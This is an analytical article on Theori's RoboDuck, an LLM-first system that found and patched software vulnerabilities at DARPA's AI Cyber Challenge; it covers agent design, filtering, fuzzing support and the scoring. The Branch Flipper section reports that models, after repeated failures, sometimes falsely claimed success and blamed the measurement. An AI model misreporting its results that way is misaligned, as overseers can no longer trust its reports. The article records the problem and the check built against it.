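# Theori's RoboDuck at the AI Cyber Challenge and the case for LLM-first vulnerability discovery

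## What did the competition ask for, and what did Theori mean by "LLM-first"?

RoboDuck is a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities with no human help. The security firm Theori built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition, and took third place in August 2025. The standard automatic way to find vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. Theori instead gave most of the work to large language models (LLMs) and kept fuzzing as a backup, a design it called "LLM-first".

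### The competition

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the challenge with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the challenge aimed to secure the open-source software that underlies critical infrastructure. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 entrants to seven finalists.

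*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final, based on the organisers' database and the finalists' code. The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could repair or steer a system. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. Teams earned no points for spending less, but a system that exceeded either budget scored no further points.

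The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real projects in C and Java, ranging from libexif, a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines, to Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in these challenges, most of them written by hand to imitate historical bugs. Bugs they had not planted also counted. Sixteen challenges were full-mode, which required the system to search a whole codebase. The other 32 were delta-mode, in which the system received one code change and scored only for bugs that the change had introduced or exposed. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), teams had twelve hours for each full-mode challenge and six for each delta-mode one, with up to eight challenges running at once.

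All the projects were set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so every scored challenge came with harnesses. A harness is a small program that feeds an input into the code under test. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a vulnerability counted only if some input to a harness crashed the program, so even a team that avoided fuzzing had to present its findings as crashing inputs.

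### A bug that random inputs rarely reach

Suppose a C program imports compressed address book files. After decompressing one, the program looks for a line that begins with `nickname=` and copies the rest of the line into a buffer with room for 32 characters. Its programmer forgot to check the length, so a 40-letter nickname runs past the end of the buffer.

A harness for this program takes a string of bytes and passes it to the import function as though it were a file. In an ordinary build, the surplus letters might overwrite neighbouring data with no visible effect. Fuzzing therefore usually relies on a sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into the program that makes hidden errors like this cause a crash.

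A fuzzer can call the harness thousands of times a second, but blind guessing would still be hopeless. Even without the compression, the nine characters of `nickname=` would appear at a given position in only about one in 4.7 × 10²¹ random strings. Practical fuzzers improve on guessing by recording which parts of the code each input reaches, keeping any input that reaches something new, and varying it further, so they can often assemble a keyword piece by piece. They can also start from seeds, which are sample inputs that already work. Compression makes both methods less effective here. Altering a byte of a compressed file usually produces a file that the decompressor rejects, and lengthening the nickname inside a valid file takes several coordinated changes at once.

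Other conventional techniques also have trouble with this program. Symbolic execution treats the input bytes as unknowns and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. This works well for a few arithmetic conditions, but a decompressor's loops can produce more conditions than a solver can handle. Static analysis examines code for bugs without running it. It might well flag the unchecked copy, but probably along with many harmless ones, and it would not supply a file that causes the crash.

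A person who reads the import function can see the missing check and write a few lines of Python that build the long nickname, compress it and save the result. A language model can try to do the same. A suspected bug is only a bug candidate, a description in words, until an input triggers it. An input that reproducibly triggers the bug through a harness is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). This example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues list planted vulnerabilities in the final that were similarly hard to reach, behind zlib compression, URL encoding and Unicode normalisation.

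### What earned points

A PoV was worth 2 points and a patch 6. Organisers also sent out static-analysis reports, some of them false, and a correct verdict on one earned 1 point. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline. DARPA multiplied each by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

so a PoV that arrived six hours into a twelve-hour challenge earned 1.5 points.

Teams could earn more by submitting a bundle, a statement that certain findings concerned the same vulnerability. Correctly linking a PoV to its patch added half their combined value. A PoV and patch submitted immediately and linked correctly earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, and linking one of the organisers' reports as well added 3 more. Teams lost points for wrong links, and an accuracy multiplier reduced a team's score on a challenge as its share of wrong submissions rose.

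In the semifinal, a team could patch only a bug that it had already triggered. The final allowed patches without a PoV, which mattered especially for a design like Theori's, but such a patch had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers held for that bug. A system able to recognise a bug from the code alone could therefore score three times the value of a PoV without causing a crash, which a system that learned of bugs only through fuzzer crashes could not do.

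### Theori and its route to the final

Theori has staff in the United States and South Korea and a long record in capture-the-flag contests, in which teams compete to break into deliberately vulnerable software. Its team, The Duck, belongs to the Maple Mallard Magistrates, the group that won the contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024 for the third year running. Some of its members had worked on Mayhem, which won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. In that competition, automatic systems worked on small programs written for it, and fuzzing and symbolic execution were among the typical techniques. Theori therefore already had experience with the alternatives when it turned to language models.

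According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), the company assigned only two employees to the project, and the organisers did not accept its proposal until May 2024. Three months later, RoboDuck won $2 million and a place in the final. Theori says it came first in the semifinal, with the most achievements and the widest range of bug classes.

In the same article, Theori described its 2024 design as one that "uses LLMs to enhance the efficacy of these existing methods", meaning conventional static and dynamic analysis. Yet Theori (2025) later wrote that it had opted for an LLM-first approach "from the outset". A larger budget probably explains part of the shift. The semifinal allowed $100 of model credits per challenge, and Theori calculated that having the cheapest available model read the Linux kernel once would cost about $130. The final allowed $50,000 for 53 challenges,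 including five unscored ones, or more than $900 each. Having models read whole codebases had become affordable, and the term "LLM-first" fits the 2025 system better than its predecessor.

### Why put language models first?

Theori used "LLM-first" to mean that language models would be the main tool for every part of the challenge, with fuzzing and static analysis available as backup. RoboDuck still ran fuzzers alongside its agents and got some of its bug candidates from Infer, a conventional static analyser.

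Theori gave three reasons for the choice:

- It was the most exciting and interesting way to build a system.
- Such a system would improve "for free" as language models improved.
- LLM agents already showed great promise in security work when DARPA announced the competition in 2023.

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their output until it finishes a task. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts agents with a "fuzzing-first" system, in which fuzzers find the crashes and a model only writes the patches. Theori thought such a system could be competitive but would use little of what the models could do. It wanted to know whether agents could work like human security researchers, who read code, suspect a bug and then construct an input to test for it, and whether this would find more than fuzzing alone.

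Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Wanting to do interesting work is not evidence that the design is better, and Theori did not present it as evidence. The remark about free improvement is a forecast, which the models released since the final have tested. Only the judgement about agents concerned what was known at the time, and it was a bet that a promising approach would work. In its 2024 article, Theori still complained that models made up nonsense and that patching was much harder to get working than expected.

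### Seven designs

The finalists divided the work between models and conventional tools quite differently. The table, based on the description by Zhang and colleagues, orders their designs roughly from the most fuzzing-centred to the most reliant on models.

| Team and system | Main idea | Use of LLMs in finding and triggering bugs | Agent that writes PoVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | Conventional fuzzing and program analysis, kept simple | Supporting jobs such as writing seeds | No |
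| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | Fuzzing under a central task distributor | Seeds, and bug candidates that go straight to patching | No |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Fixed workflows that split the job into small steps | Where conventional tools fall short | Yes |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components | Input grammars, guidance for fuzzers, bug candidates | Yes |
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | An ensemble that keeps any technique with something to add, symbolic execution included | Seeds, input generators, bug candidates | Yes |
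| Theori, RoboDuck | Agents that work on bug candidates | Main method, with fuzzing as backup | Yes |
| Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | Simple architecture with 23 separate LLM strategies | Main method, with a plain fuzzer alongside | Yes |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, but the bottom is not very controversial. Shortly before the results, Trail of Bits, a rival finalist, grouped the teams based on interviews, without having seen the other teams' code. Its *AIxCC finals* puts only Theori and Fuzzing Brain in an "AI-first" group and calls Fuzzing Brain the more AI-forward of the two.

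### Was RoboDuck the only system of its kind?

Theori ends its article on RoboDuck by saying that using LLMs to craft PoVs directly was "not a choice taken by other teams". This is wrong. Zhang and colleagues count five finalists with agents that generate PoVs: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish. Members of three rival teams, Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, helped write the study, but the count is based on the code each team submitted, and at least two experts reviewed every codebase.

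Fuzzing Brain is the clearest counterexample. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) describes ten LLM strategies for producing PoVs. The basic delta-mode strategy gives a model the code change and the harness source, and asks for a Python script that writes a single input file. The system runs the script, then runs the harness on that file, without fuzzing, to check whether the program crashes. If it doesn't, the model receives the harness's output and a summary of the code the input reached, and tries again. After five failures, another model takes over. Before the results were announced, Trail of Bits put the share of Fuzzing Brain's PoVs that came from direct AI reasoning at about 90%, based on an interview.

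Theori may not have known. It published the article on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results and the first four systems became public.

The same article opens with a more careful version of the claim, that only RoboDuck had a full pipeline for developing PoVs without fuzzing, symbolic execution or related techniques. This version is only slightly stronger. For full-mode challenges, Fuzzing Brain used static analysis to list the functions a harness could reach, then had models rank them by how likely they were to be vulnerable and write inputs for the suspects. None of these steps requires a fuzzer. Fuzzing Brain also put less effort into fuzzing than Theori did. It ran only libFuzzer, a standard tool, whereas RoboDuck gave its fuzzers seeds collected before the competition and had an agent write further inputs for code they had failed to reach.

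RoboDuck differs mainly in how it organises the work. Zhang and colleagues call it the most agentic of the seven architectures and say it is built entirely around bug candidates, from finding and filtering them to producing PoVs, patches and bundles. It was the only finalist that judged the organisers' static-analysis reports primarily by matching them against its own list of candidates. Its agents also have more freedom than Fuzzing Brain's models. A Fuzzing Brain script sets in advance what the model will see and when, while a RoboDuck agent chooses whether to search the source, use a debugger or try an input. Team Atlanta and Shellphish also gave their PoV agents debuggers, but as one method within much larger fuzzing operations. Of the five teams with such agents, only Theori did not give them advice tailored to particular classes of vulnerability.

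## How does RoboDuck find a bug and prove it?

RoboDuck starts with thousands of bug candidates and tries to end with a few inputs that crash the program. It filters the candidates first with a quick model score and then with a slower agent. For each candidate that remains, other agents try to write an input that triggers the bug, called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). To save time, RoboDuck starts work on the patch and the PoV simultaneously.

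### Where candidates come from

In a full-mode challenge, many candidates come from Infer, Meta's static analyser. Theori chose it because it supports several languages and needs no project-specific rules. Infer tracks the values variables could take as functions call one another, and generally reports operations it cannot prove safe. The lack of a proof is weak evidence of a bug, and under Theori's workflow and criteria, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false positives. Infer also missed real bugs, partly because of faults in its overflow checks, some of which Theori repaired. Infer needs to follow a project's compilation, which proved harder for Java than for C, and Theori left it out of the submitted system for Java.

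Language models supply other candidates by reading the source code, which RoboDuck divides into parts. In 2024, Theori had dismissed the idea of asking a model to find the bugs in all the code at once, because a large codebase did not fit in a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and models did worse as the window filled up. In one of RoboDuck's modes, a model gets a single function with little else. In the other, it gets several whole files, which RoboDuck selects so that related code appears together. The additional code helps because a copy operation that looks unsafe may be harmless if the calling function has already checked the length.

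Two different models do each kind of reading. Each reading is a single prompt and answer without tools, because running agents over a whole codebase would cost too much. Theori reports that these readings found several bugs that conventional techniques had missed, though they too produced many false positives.

Delta-mode challenges are small enough for agents to analyze. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code changes with planted vulnerabilities ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. RoboDuck gives the change to two agents in parallel. One receives the complete change, and the other receives only the files that the compiler uses. Theori says this analysis produces far fewer false positives, and publishes an example in which an agent identified all three vulnerabilities in a change to the web server nginx and reported nothing else.

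### A cheap score, then an expensive reading

Trying to trigger or patch every candidate would waste most of the budget, so RoboDuck filters them in two stages.

To score a candidate, a model reads it and answers with one token (a word or part of a word), either "likely" or "unlikely". The model chooses a token by assigning a probability to each possibility, and some providers make the logarithms of these probabilities available. RoboDuck uses these log-probabilities rather than the answer itself. For example, a log-probability of −0.11 for "likely" means a probability of about 0.9. Identical requests can give slightly different probabilities, so RoboDuck takes several samples to produce a score between 0 and 1. It can then rank thousands of candidates that a plain yes or no would leave tied.

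An agent then examines the candidates with the highest scores. It can browse the source code, and it either rejects a candidate or adds details that will help to trigger the bug. Theori puts the cost at about $0.001 per report for the score and $0.50 for the agent, which sees at most the top 20%. For 10,000 reports, the sum is:

- Scoring all of them: 10,000 × $0.001 = $10.
- Sending the top 20% to the agent: 2,000 × $0.50 = $1,000.
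- Sending all of them to the agent instead: 10,000 × $0.50 = $5,000.

The filter saves almost $4,000, but $1,010 is still more than the final's average model budget of about $940 per challenge, which also had to cover PoVs and patches. RoboDuck therefore also caps spending on each task, and the agent may stop well before it has checked the top 20% of reports. Costs also vary. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), a commentary on logs of RoboDuck's agents, gives $0.004 for filtering one candidate and $0.80 for the agent's check, which would bring the total for 10,000 reports to $1,640. Theori warns in the notes to its published code that the system can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour.

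The saving is worthwhile only if the real bugs score well. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, about ten would be real at the 99.9% false-alarm rate. A random fifth of the reports would contain two of them on average. Even if all ten scored in the top fifth, the agent would still have to separate them from 1,990 false alarms.

Theori's article gives no figure for how many real bugs the filter discards, and studies of similar filters have had mixed results. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial code, found that methods combining language models with static analysis removed 94–98% of false positives while keeping most of the real bugs. But in tests reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), filters that relied on the judgement of GPT-5.5, a much newer model than any in RoboDuck, missed 27.5–45.0% of confirmed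 bugs.

The same paper explains that dismissing a warning correctly is harder than confirming one, because a single crashing input confirms a bug, while a correct dismissal requires knowing that no input could cause the error. In RoboDuck, a false alarm that passes the filter wastes some money before the PoV agents fail to trigger it. But the agents never test a real bug that the filter rejects, so RoboDuck will probably miss it unless a fuzzer finds it or another report describes it.

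### From a description to a crash

A candidate that survives goes to an agent that tries to write a PoV. Its input must be in the form that the harness expects, so a separate agent reads the harness and writes an input encoder, a Python function that turns a few meaningful parameters into the right string of bytes. For the invented address book program, the encoder might take a nickname, build the file around it and compress the result. The PoV agent could then try a longer nickname without having to handle the compression itself.

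RoboDuck tests the encoder by itself. It can encode a recognisable string, pause the program in a debugger and check that the string reached the intended variable. It then stores the encoder for later attempts on the same harness.

Some encoders were poor. *Branch Flipper*, a Theori technical report by Kim, shows one for the image library libpng that only passed its input through. Kim also had models describe the format in Kaitai Struct, a language for specifying binary files, from which a compiler generates the code. Measured against descriptions that Theori had written by hand, the share of fields the models got right rose from 73.2% to 90.8%. But in tests on 18 known bugs, agents produced PoVs for 12 with either kind of encoder, though each kind succeeded on two bugs where the other failed.

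The PoV agent cannot read the source code directly. It sends questions about the code to one sub-agent and questions about a failed attempt to another, which operates a debugger. It can also fetch an encoder and run an input. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "reach-then-exploit", in which the agent first gets the program to execute the suspect code and then alters the input until the bug causes a failure.

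Three copies of the agent work on each candidate in parallel, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. This costs more than trying one model after another, but the competition awarded fewer points for later submissions. RoboDuck runs every proposed input through the harness and counts only a crash as success, regardless of the model's own assessment. When one copy succeeds, RoboDuck stops the other two.

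### One candidate in FreeRDP

FreeRDP is an open-source program of about 500,000 lines for controlling a computer remotely. In a practice round, the organisers supplied a version with planted bugs, and RoboDuck also found one they had not planted, a calculation whose result could be too large for its variable. FreeRDP's developers fixed this bug after the organisers had copied the code and after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have remembered the fix.

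The candidate came from Infer and was terse. It named a function, a line and the type of bug, and gave no useful limits on the values involved. Theori describes what the PoV agent did next:

1. It asked the source-code sub-agent for more detail about the suspected overflow.
2. It asked which of FreeRDP's harnesses could reach the function.
3. It fetched an encoder for that harness, which turned out to be very basic.
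4. It looked for an existing test message to modify, since building a complete connection request by hand would be complicated. This failed.
5. It wrote a minimal message and asked the debugging sub-agent whether the message reached the function.

The message did not get that far. The debugging sub-agent found that FreeRDP had stopped reading early because an identifier the protocol requires was not properly encoded, and it explained where the identifier belonged. The PoV agent kept revising the input and triggered the overflow after about 40 minutes and $4.25 in model costs. The source-code sub-agent had run out of turns before answering several of the PoV agent's questions. The PoV agent usually got around this by asking something simpler or more specific.

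Theori had never found this bug by fuzzing, despite running libFuzzer on FreeRDP for many hours on many cores, across many test runs and with seeds from OSS-Fuzz. Theori saw only model-written inputs reach this part of the protocol code. This is good evidence that the agents could do something Theori's fuzzing could not.

The trace is much weaker evidence of how often they could do it. Theori chose it from more than a hundred gigabytes of logs, and says that RoboDuck noticed this bug several times but rarely managed to trigger it. The $4.25 isn't the typical price of a PoV either. In Theori's test runs, the attempts cost hundreds of dollars per project, including attempts on false alarms and attempts that RoboDuck stopped because another copy had succeeded.

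### How Theori kept its agents on course

Theori compares an agent's task to a maze in which most paths are dead ends and each turn carries some risk of a mistake. Developers can make the task easier through the instructions, tools and output format they give the agent. Theori concluded from this that developers should split the task, restrict the tools, structure the output and adapt to each model.

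Giving parts of the task to sub-agents leaves the PoV agent more room in its context window for the main problem. A sub-agent may read a dozen files to answer one question, but the PoV agent receives only the answer. Splitting the task can rule out a shortcut that would have solved it all at once, but Theori thought the gain in reliability was usually worth it.

Choosing the tools took the most development time. In theory, most of the agents needed only a way to write files and a general command line. Theori avoided the command line for three reasons:

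- **Some commands do damage.** An agent that searches the Linux source code for the word "main" gets back nine megabytes of text, which overflows its context window. Other commands may run for too long or use up the machine's resources.
- **Sensible commands return too much.** To see one definition, an agent may print a whole file, and the rest is a distraction.
- **Simple questions take several steps.** Finding every function that calls another usually requires a series of commands, with a chance of error at each.

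The source-code sub-agent has tools that show the definition of a named item, list the places that refer to it, or display about 50 lines around a given point. If a search returns too many results, the tool returns an error with an instruction to narrow the search. Kim also removed tools when their use was predictable. One agent always began by reading the harness, so Kim put the harness code in that agent's instructions and removed the tool for reading it.

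Theori designed the output format to guide the model's reasoning as well as to make answers easy for software to read. The agents that examine code changes must state the conditions under which each bug would occur, including how data gets from the harness to the faulty code. Later agents receive this information, but Theori requires it mainly to make the model consider whether any input could trigger the bug, which reduces false alarms.

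Theori could often stop Claude models from repeating a mistake by adding a rule against it, because they coped well with long lists of rules. Some smaller models made up tool calls and their results, so Theori forced them to use a real tool at every step. When a PoV agent has failed several times, RoboDuck tells it to propose three explanations and test each with the debugger. Theori used such interruptions sparingly because they could also disrupt an agent close to succeeding.

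These restrictions help reconcile two descriptions of RoboDuck. Trail of Bits says its agents follow workflows constrained to stop them from wandering, while Zhang and colleagues call it the most agentic system in the final. The agents choose their next step from a set of options that Theori defined. Theori's advice is plausible and comes from watching many runs, but the article on agent design does not measure how much each lesson helped.

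### What fuzzing still does

RoboDuck's fuzzers run in the background throughout a challenge. When one finds a crash, RoboDuck groups it with similar crashes and checks whether an existing patch stops it. An agent then describes the bug and tries to match it to a known candidate. Crashes found by fuzzing therefore enter the same system as possible bugs flagged by Infer or a language model.

The fuzzers also receive every input that the PoV agents write, including those that fail to cause a crash. A failed input that satisfies a complicated file format can be an excellent seed, because a small random change may be enough to cause the crash. Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer use such a seed to crash the target before the agent did.

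An agent called Branch Flipper helps the fuzzers reach new code. It looks for functions they have reached that call functions they have never reached, usually because some condition in the code hasn't been met. Early in a run there can be more than 10,000 such places an hour, far too many for a language model, so RoboDuck first waits to see whether the fuzzers get through by making random changes to their inputs. It then asks a model whether the condition can be met at all, and gives priority to the places that lead to the most unexplored code.

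Branch Flipper starts with an input that already reaches the first function. It converts the bytes into labelled fields, and a model writes a script that changes them to satisfy the condition. RoboDuck runs the result and records which lines the program executed. If the attempt fails, RoboDuck tells the model how close it came, and the model tries again. Kim found that after several failures, models sometimes reported that they had succeeded and that the measurement was wrong. When this happens, RoboDuck requires at least one more attempt.

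Kim tested Branch Flipper in three ways, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstacles selected in advance as solvable | 26 of 47 overcome (55%) |
| A 24-hour run alongside libFuzzer, starting with public OSS-Fuzz seeds | 21 of 116 overcome (18%) |
| Known bugs triggered by PoV agents | 15 of 18 with Branch Flipper, 12 of 18 without |

The 24-hour run is the most realistic test of assistance for fuzzers. The success rate was only 18%, but OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed these projects extensively, so many of the easy obstacles were probably gone. Kim thinks the true rate could be as high as 27%, because the automatic check may have missed some successes. The test does not show how many extra bugs the fuzzers found as a result.

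The improvement in PoVs is promising but uncertain. With Branch Flipper, the agents triggered four bugs that they had missed without it, but failed on one that they had triggered without it. Total model costs fell from $17 to $11. There is only one result for each bug in each condition, so luck could explain much of the difference. If Branch Flipper had no effect, a split of four to one or better in its favour would still occur about one time in five.

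Fuzzing plays a slightly larger role in RoboDuck than Theori suggests by calling it a backup. RoboDuck can produce a PoV without fuzzing, and Theori says that the agents in its published traces did so. But in normal operation the fuzzers also collect inputs that reach particular functions, which Branch Flipper and the PoV agents can use as starting points. Producing a single PoV may use both methods. For example, a fuzzer might find an input that reaches the right function, an agent might get it past a difficult check, and a fuzzer might then make the final change that causes the crash.

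## What do the final's results say about the approach?

Theori finished third with 210.7 points, just behind Trail of Bits on 219.4 and far behind Team Atlanta on 392.8. The results partly support the LLM-first approach, mainly in Java. But Theori lost so many points to an outage and wrong submissions that its final rank is a poor measure of how well RoboDuck finds bugs. The table shows the scores and costs that Zhang and colleagues took from the competition's records.

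| Team | PoVs in C | PoVs in Java | Patches | Verdicts on reports | Bundles | Final score | Spending on models | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
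| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $600 | $7,800 |

Only about a quarter of Theori's points came from PoVs. Most came from patches and from linking patches to PoVs, so the final score mainly measures what a system did after finding a bug. Theori found and fixed more bugs than Trail of Bits, which finished ahead of it. RoboDuck found 34 vulnerabilities, according to a press release (Theori, 2025), and produced 20 correct patches. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its own system found 28 and patched 19.

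### Strong in Java, weak in C

Theori earned the most points for Java PoVs, and Fuzzing Brain, the other team that relied mainly on models to find bugs, came second. In C, these two teams had the lowest PoV scores apart from Lacrosse, whose system broke down early.

The best argument against the LLM-first approach is the performance of 42-b3yond-6ug, whose system centred on fuzzing. It earned 70.1 points for PoVs in both languages, against Theori's 54.3, and spent about a tenth as much on models. Its final score was low largely because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points.

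After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps explain the difference between the languages. Their parallel-fuzzing baseline ran ordinary fuzzers side by side, sharing useful inputs, with no language model. Nearly every finalist's system included something similar. They recorded which of the 63 planted vulnerabilities the baseline triggered and compared these with the ones the finalists had proved.

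| | Planted | Triggered by the baseline | Missed by the baseline, proved by a finalist | Triggered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did badly in Java partly because the inputs had to be in more complicated formats, such as XML. Many of the Java bugs also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. In addition, OSS-Fuzz supplied worse seeds for Java than for C.

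The figure for C is high partly because the organisers chose mostly easy targets for fuzzing in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, which they wanted to use to test patching and the handling of duplicates. These three projects contained 21 of the 40 C bugs, so the baseline's 75% success rate is not a good estimate of the share of C vulnerabilities that fuzzing can find in general.

### The bugs that fuzzing missed

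Of the 22 bugs that only the finalists proved, 15 were in delta-mode challenges. A language model can read a code change and write an input aimed at it, whereas an ordinary fuzzer does not target particular code. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but neither found a delta-mode bug that every system without directed fuzzing had missed.

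Some of these bugs required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF containing an interactive form. Others required the input to satisfy a condition that gives a fuzzer little sign of progress, such as a regular expression or an arithmetic check. The finalists triggered two curl bugs even though the program reached the faulty code through a function pointer, which meant the source didn't name the function where it was called.

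Nobody triggered two other curl bugs. One required input encrypted with AES and then encoded in Base64, and the other required a series of bitwise operations. Zhang and colleagues think models failed because their errors accumulated over the many steps.

They attribute most of the finalists' advantage over the baseline to language models. Few teams had improved their fuzzers without using models. Theori, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain had added little except models to basic fuzzing, yet each proved several bugs that the baseline missed. This is good evidence that models helped, but weaker evidence for an LLM-first approach, because six finalists, including the fuzzing-centred 42-b3yond-6ug, each proved between 7 and 16 of these bugs.

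The finalists also missed bugs that the baseline triggered, often for mundane reasons. One bug in systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so a system that tried each input once would discard a valid PoV. Five bugs in shadowsocks differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the baseline could have reached the top three if combined with a fairly simple patching agent and software that ran reliably. On that estimate, a team could have matched Theori's result without using models to find bugs.

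### Was RoboDuck cheaper?

Theori earned 6.63 points per $1,000, the most of any team. Trail of Bits earned 5.54 and Team Atlanta 3.80. RoboDuck also spent the least per patched vulnerability, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, DARPA's manager for the competition, presented at the award ceremony.

These figures show that an LLM-first system doesn't have to be expensive. Theori spent about half as much on models as Trail of Bits, which used them more selectively. But the figures do not show that Theori's design was more efficient than its rivals, since teams had no reason to save money. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits, while Theori used less than a quarter of each. The extra spending probably went partly on harder bugs, which would raise the cost per point. RoboDuck also stopped scoring long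 before the end, and it is unclear how much it would have spent on the remaining challenges.

Theori's advantage disappears if only PoV points count. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 1.76 PoV points per $1,000 of total spending, and Theori earned 1.71. The difference is too small to matter, but these figures don't support the idea that agents find bugs more cheaply than fuzzers.

### The outage

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. RoboDuck competed well at first but stopped gaining points after the fourth phase. Trail of Bits' system stopped gaining after the third.

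Zhang and colleagues think the same Wireshark challenge probably caused both failures. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and the compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk, enough to crash a system that managed its disks badly. RoboDuck also seems not to have cleaned up after finished challenges, since its logs show models still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. These explanations are tentative because each team chose which logs to send to the organisers.

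Theori had already identified this kind of weakness in its article on the system, writing that the main failures it had needed to fix were in the supporting software rather than the basic approach. RoboDuck builds a project separately for debugging, measuring coverage, static analysis, each sanitizer and each attempted patch. It runs these builds on a fixed set of machines, so a project as large as Wireshark was likely to cause trouble.

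The outage affected C much more than Java. According to the study's list of planted bugs, 22 of the 23 Java bugs were in the first two phases. But seven C bugs were in the last phase, and six more were in the Wireshark challenge that may have caused the outage. At 2 points per PoV, these 13 bugs could have earned Theori up to 26 points, almost exactly the margin by which it trailed 42-b3yond-6ug in C. The outage would explain that whole margin only if RoboDuck had missed all 13 bugs and would otherwise have proved each one immediately.

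The outage therefore probably explains only some of Theori's weakness in C. Fuzzing Brain had almost the same C score, and Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the three teams with severe stability problems.

Theori's lead in Java looks better than it was because Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge from poi, a library for Microsoft Office files. Seven of the 23 planted Java bugs were in poi. Team Atlanta still finished only 4.6 points behind Theori for Java PoVs, so three quick PoVs in poi would have put it ahead.

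### How RoboDuck patches a bug

The patching agent, which does not wait for a PoV, works much like an ordinary coding assistant. Like the PoV agent, it can ask a sub-agent questions about the source code. It writes its fix as a diff, a list of lines to remove and add. Models often get the position of a change slightly wrong, so RoboDuck compares the diff with the source to find where the change belongs and corrects small mismatches.

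RoboDuck then builds the patched program, runs the project's own tests and checks that any known PoVs no longer cause a crash. If a PoV appears later, RoboDuck runs it against the existing patch. If the program still crashes, the agent starts again, and the new PoV becomes one of the tests.

RoboDuck may submit a patch even if no PoV ever appears. It first waits at least 45 minutes and considers how well its patches for proven bugs have done. In a six-hour challenge, a 45-minute wait reduces a patch's value only from 6 points to about 5.6. Trail of Bits reported, based on an interview before the results, that Theori would submit up to two of these speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta submitted no speculative patches.

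At least one of Theori's speculative patches seems to have been right. RoboDuck correctly linked a patch to one of the organisers' static-analysis reports without including a PoV, which only systems able to patch without PoVs could do.

### What wrong answers cost

The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) gives the accuracy multiplier for a challenge as

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were correct. The penalty is tiny at first and then grows quickly:

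| Share correct (r) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 |
| 0.3 | 0.7599 |

A team that immediately submits a PoV, a patch and a bundle linking them, all correct, scores 12 points. If it then submits two wrong patches, r falls to 3/5 and the team loses only 0.3 points. A correct patch would have added more than 5 points, so an occasional guess is worthwhile even when it is unlikely to be right. But if the team submits ten wrong patches instead, r falls to 3/13 and it loses 4.2 points.

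Many of Theori's submissions were wrong. Only 61.8% of its 55 counted PoVs and 31.7% of its 63 counted patches were correct, compared with 90.3% and 79.2% for Trail of Bits. The multiplier lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points, the largest loss of any team, and Trail of Bits' score by 0.6.

This was enough to decide second place. The scoreboard in Carney gives each team's points before penalties:

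- Theori: 58.1 for PoVs + 110.3 for patches + 5.0 for verdicts on reports + 53.6 for bundles = 227.0.
- Trail of Bits: 52.5 + 101.2 + 1.0 + 65.3 = 220.0.

The category scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues are lower because they already include the penalties. With the same submissions and no penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. But other teams might have submitted more patches if mistakes had not been penalized.

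### Did speculative patches cause the errors?

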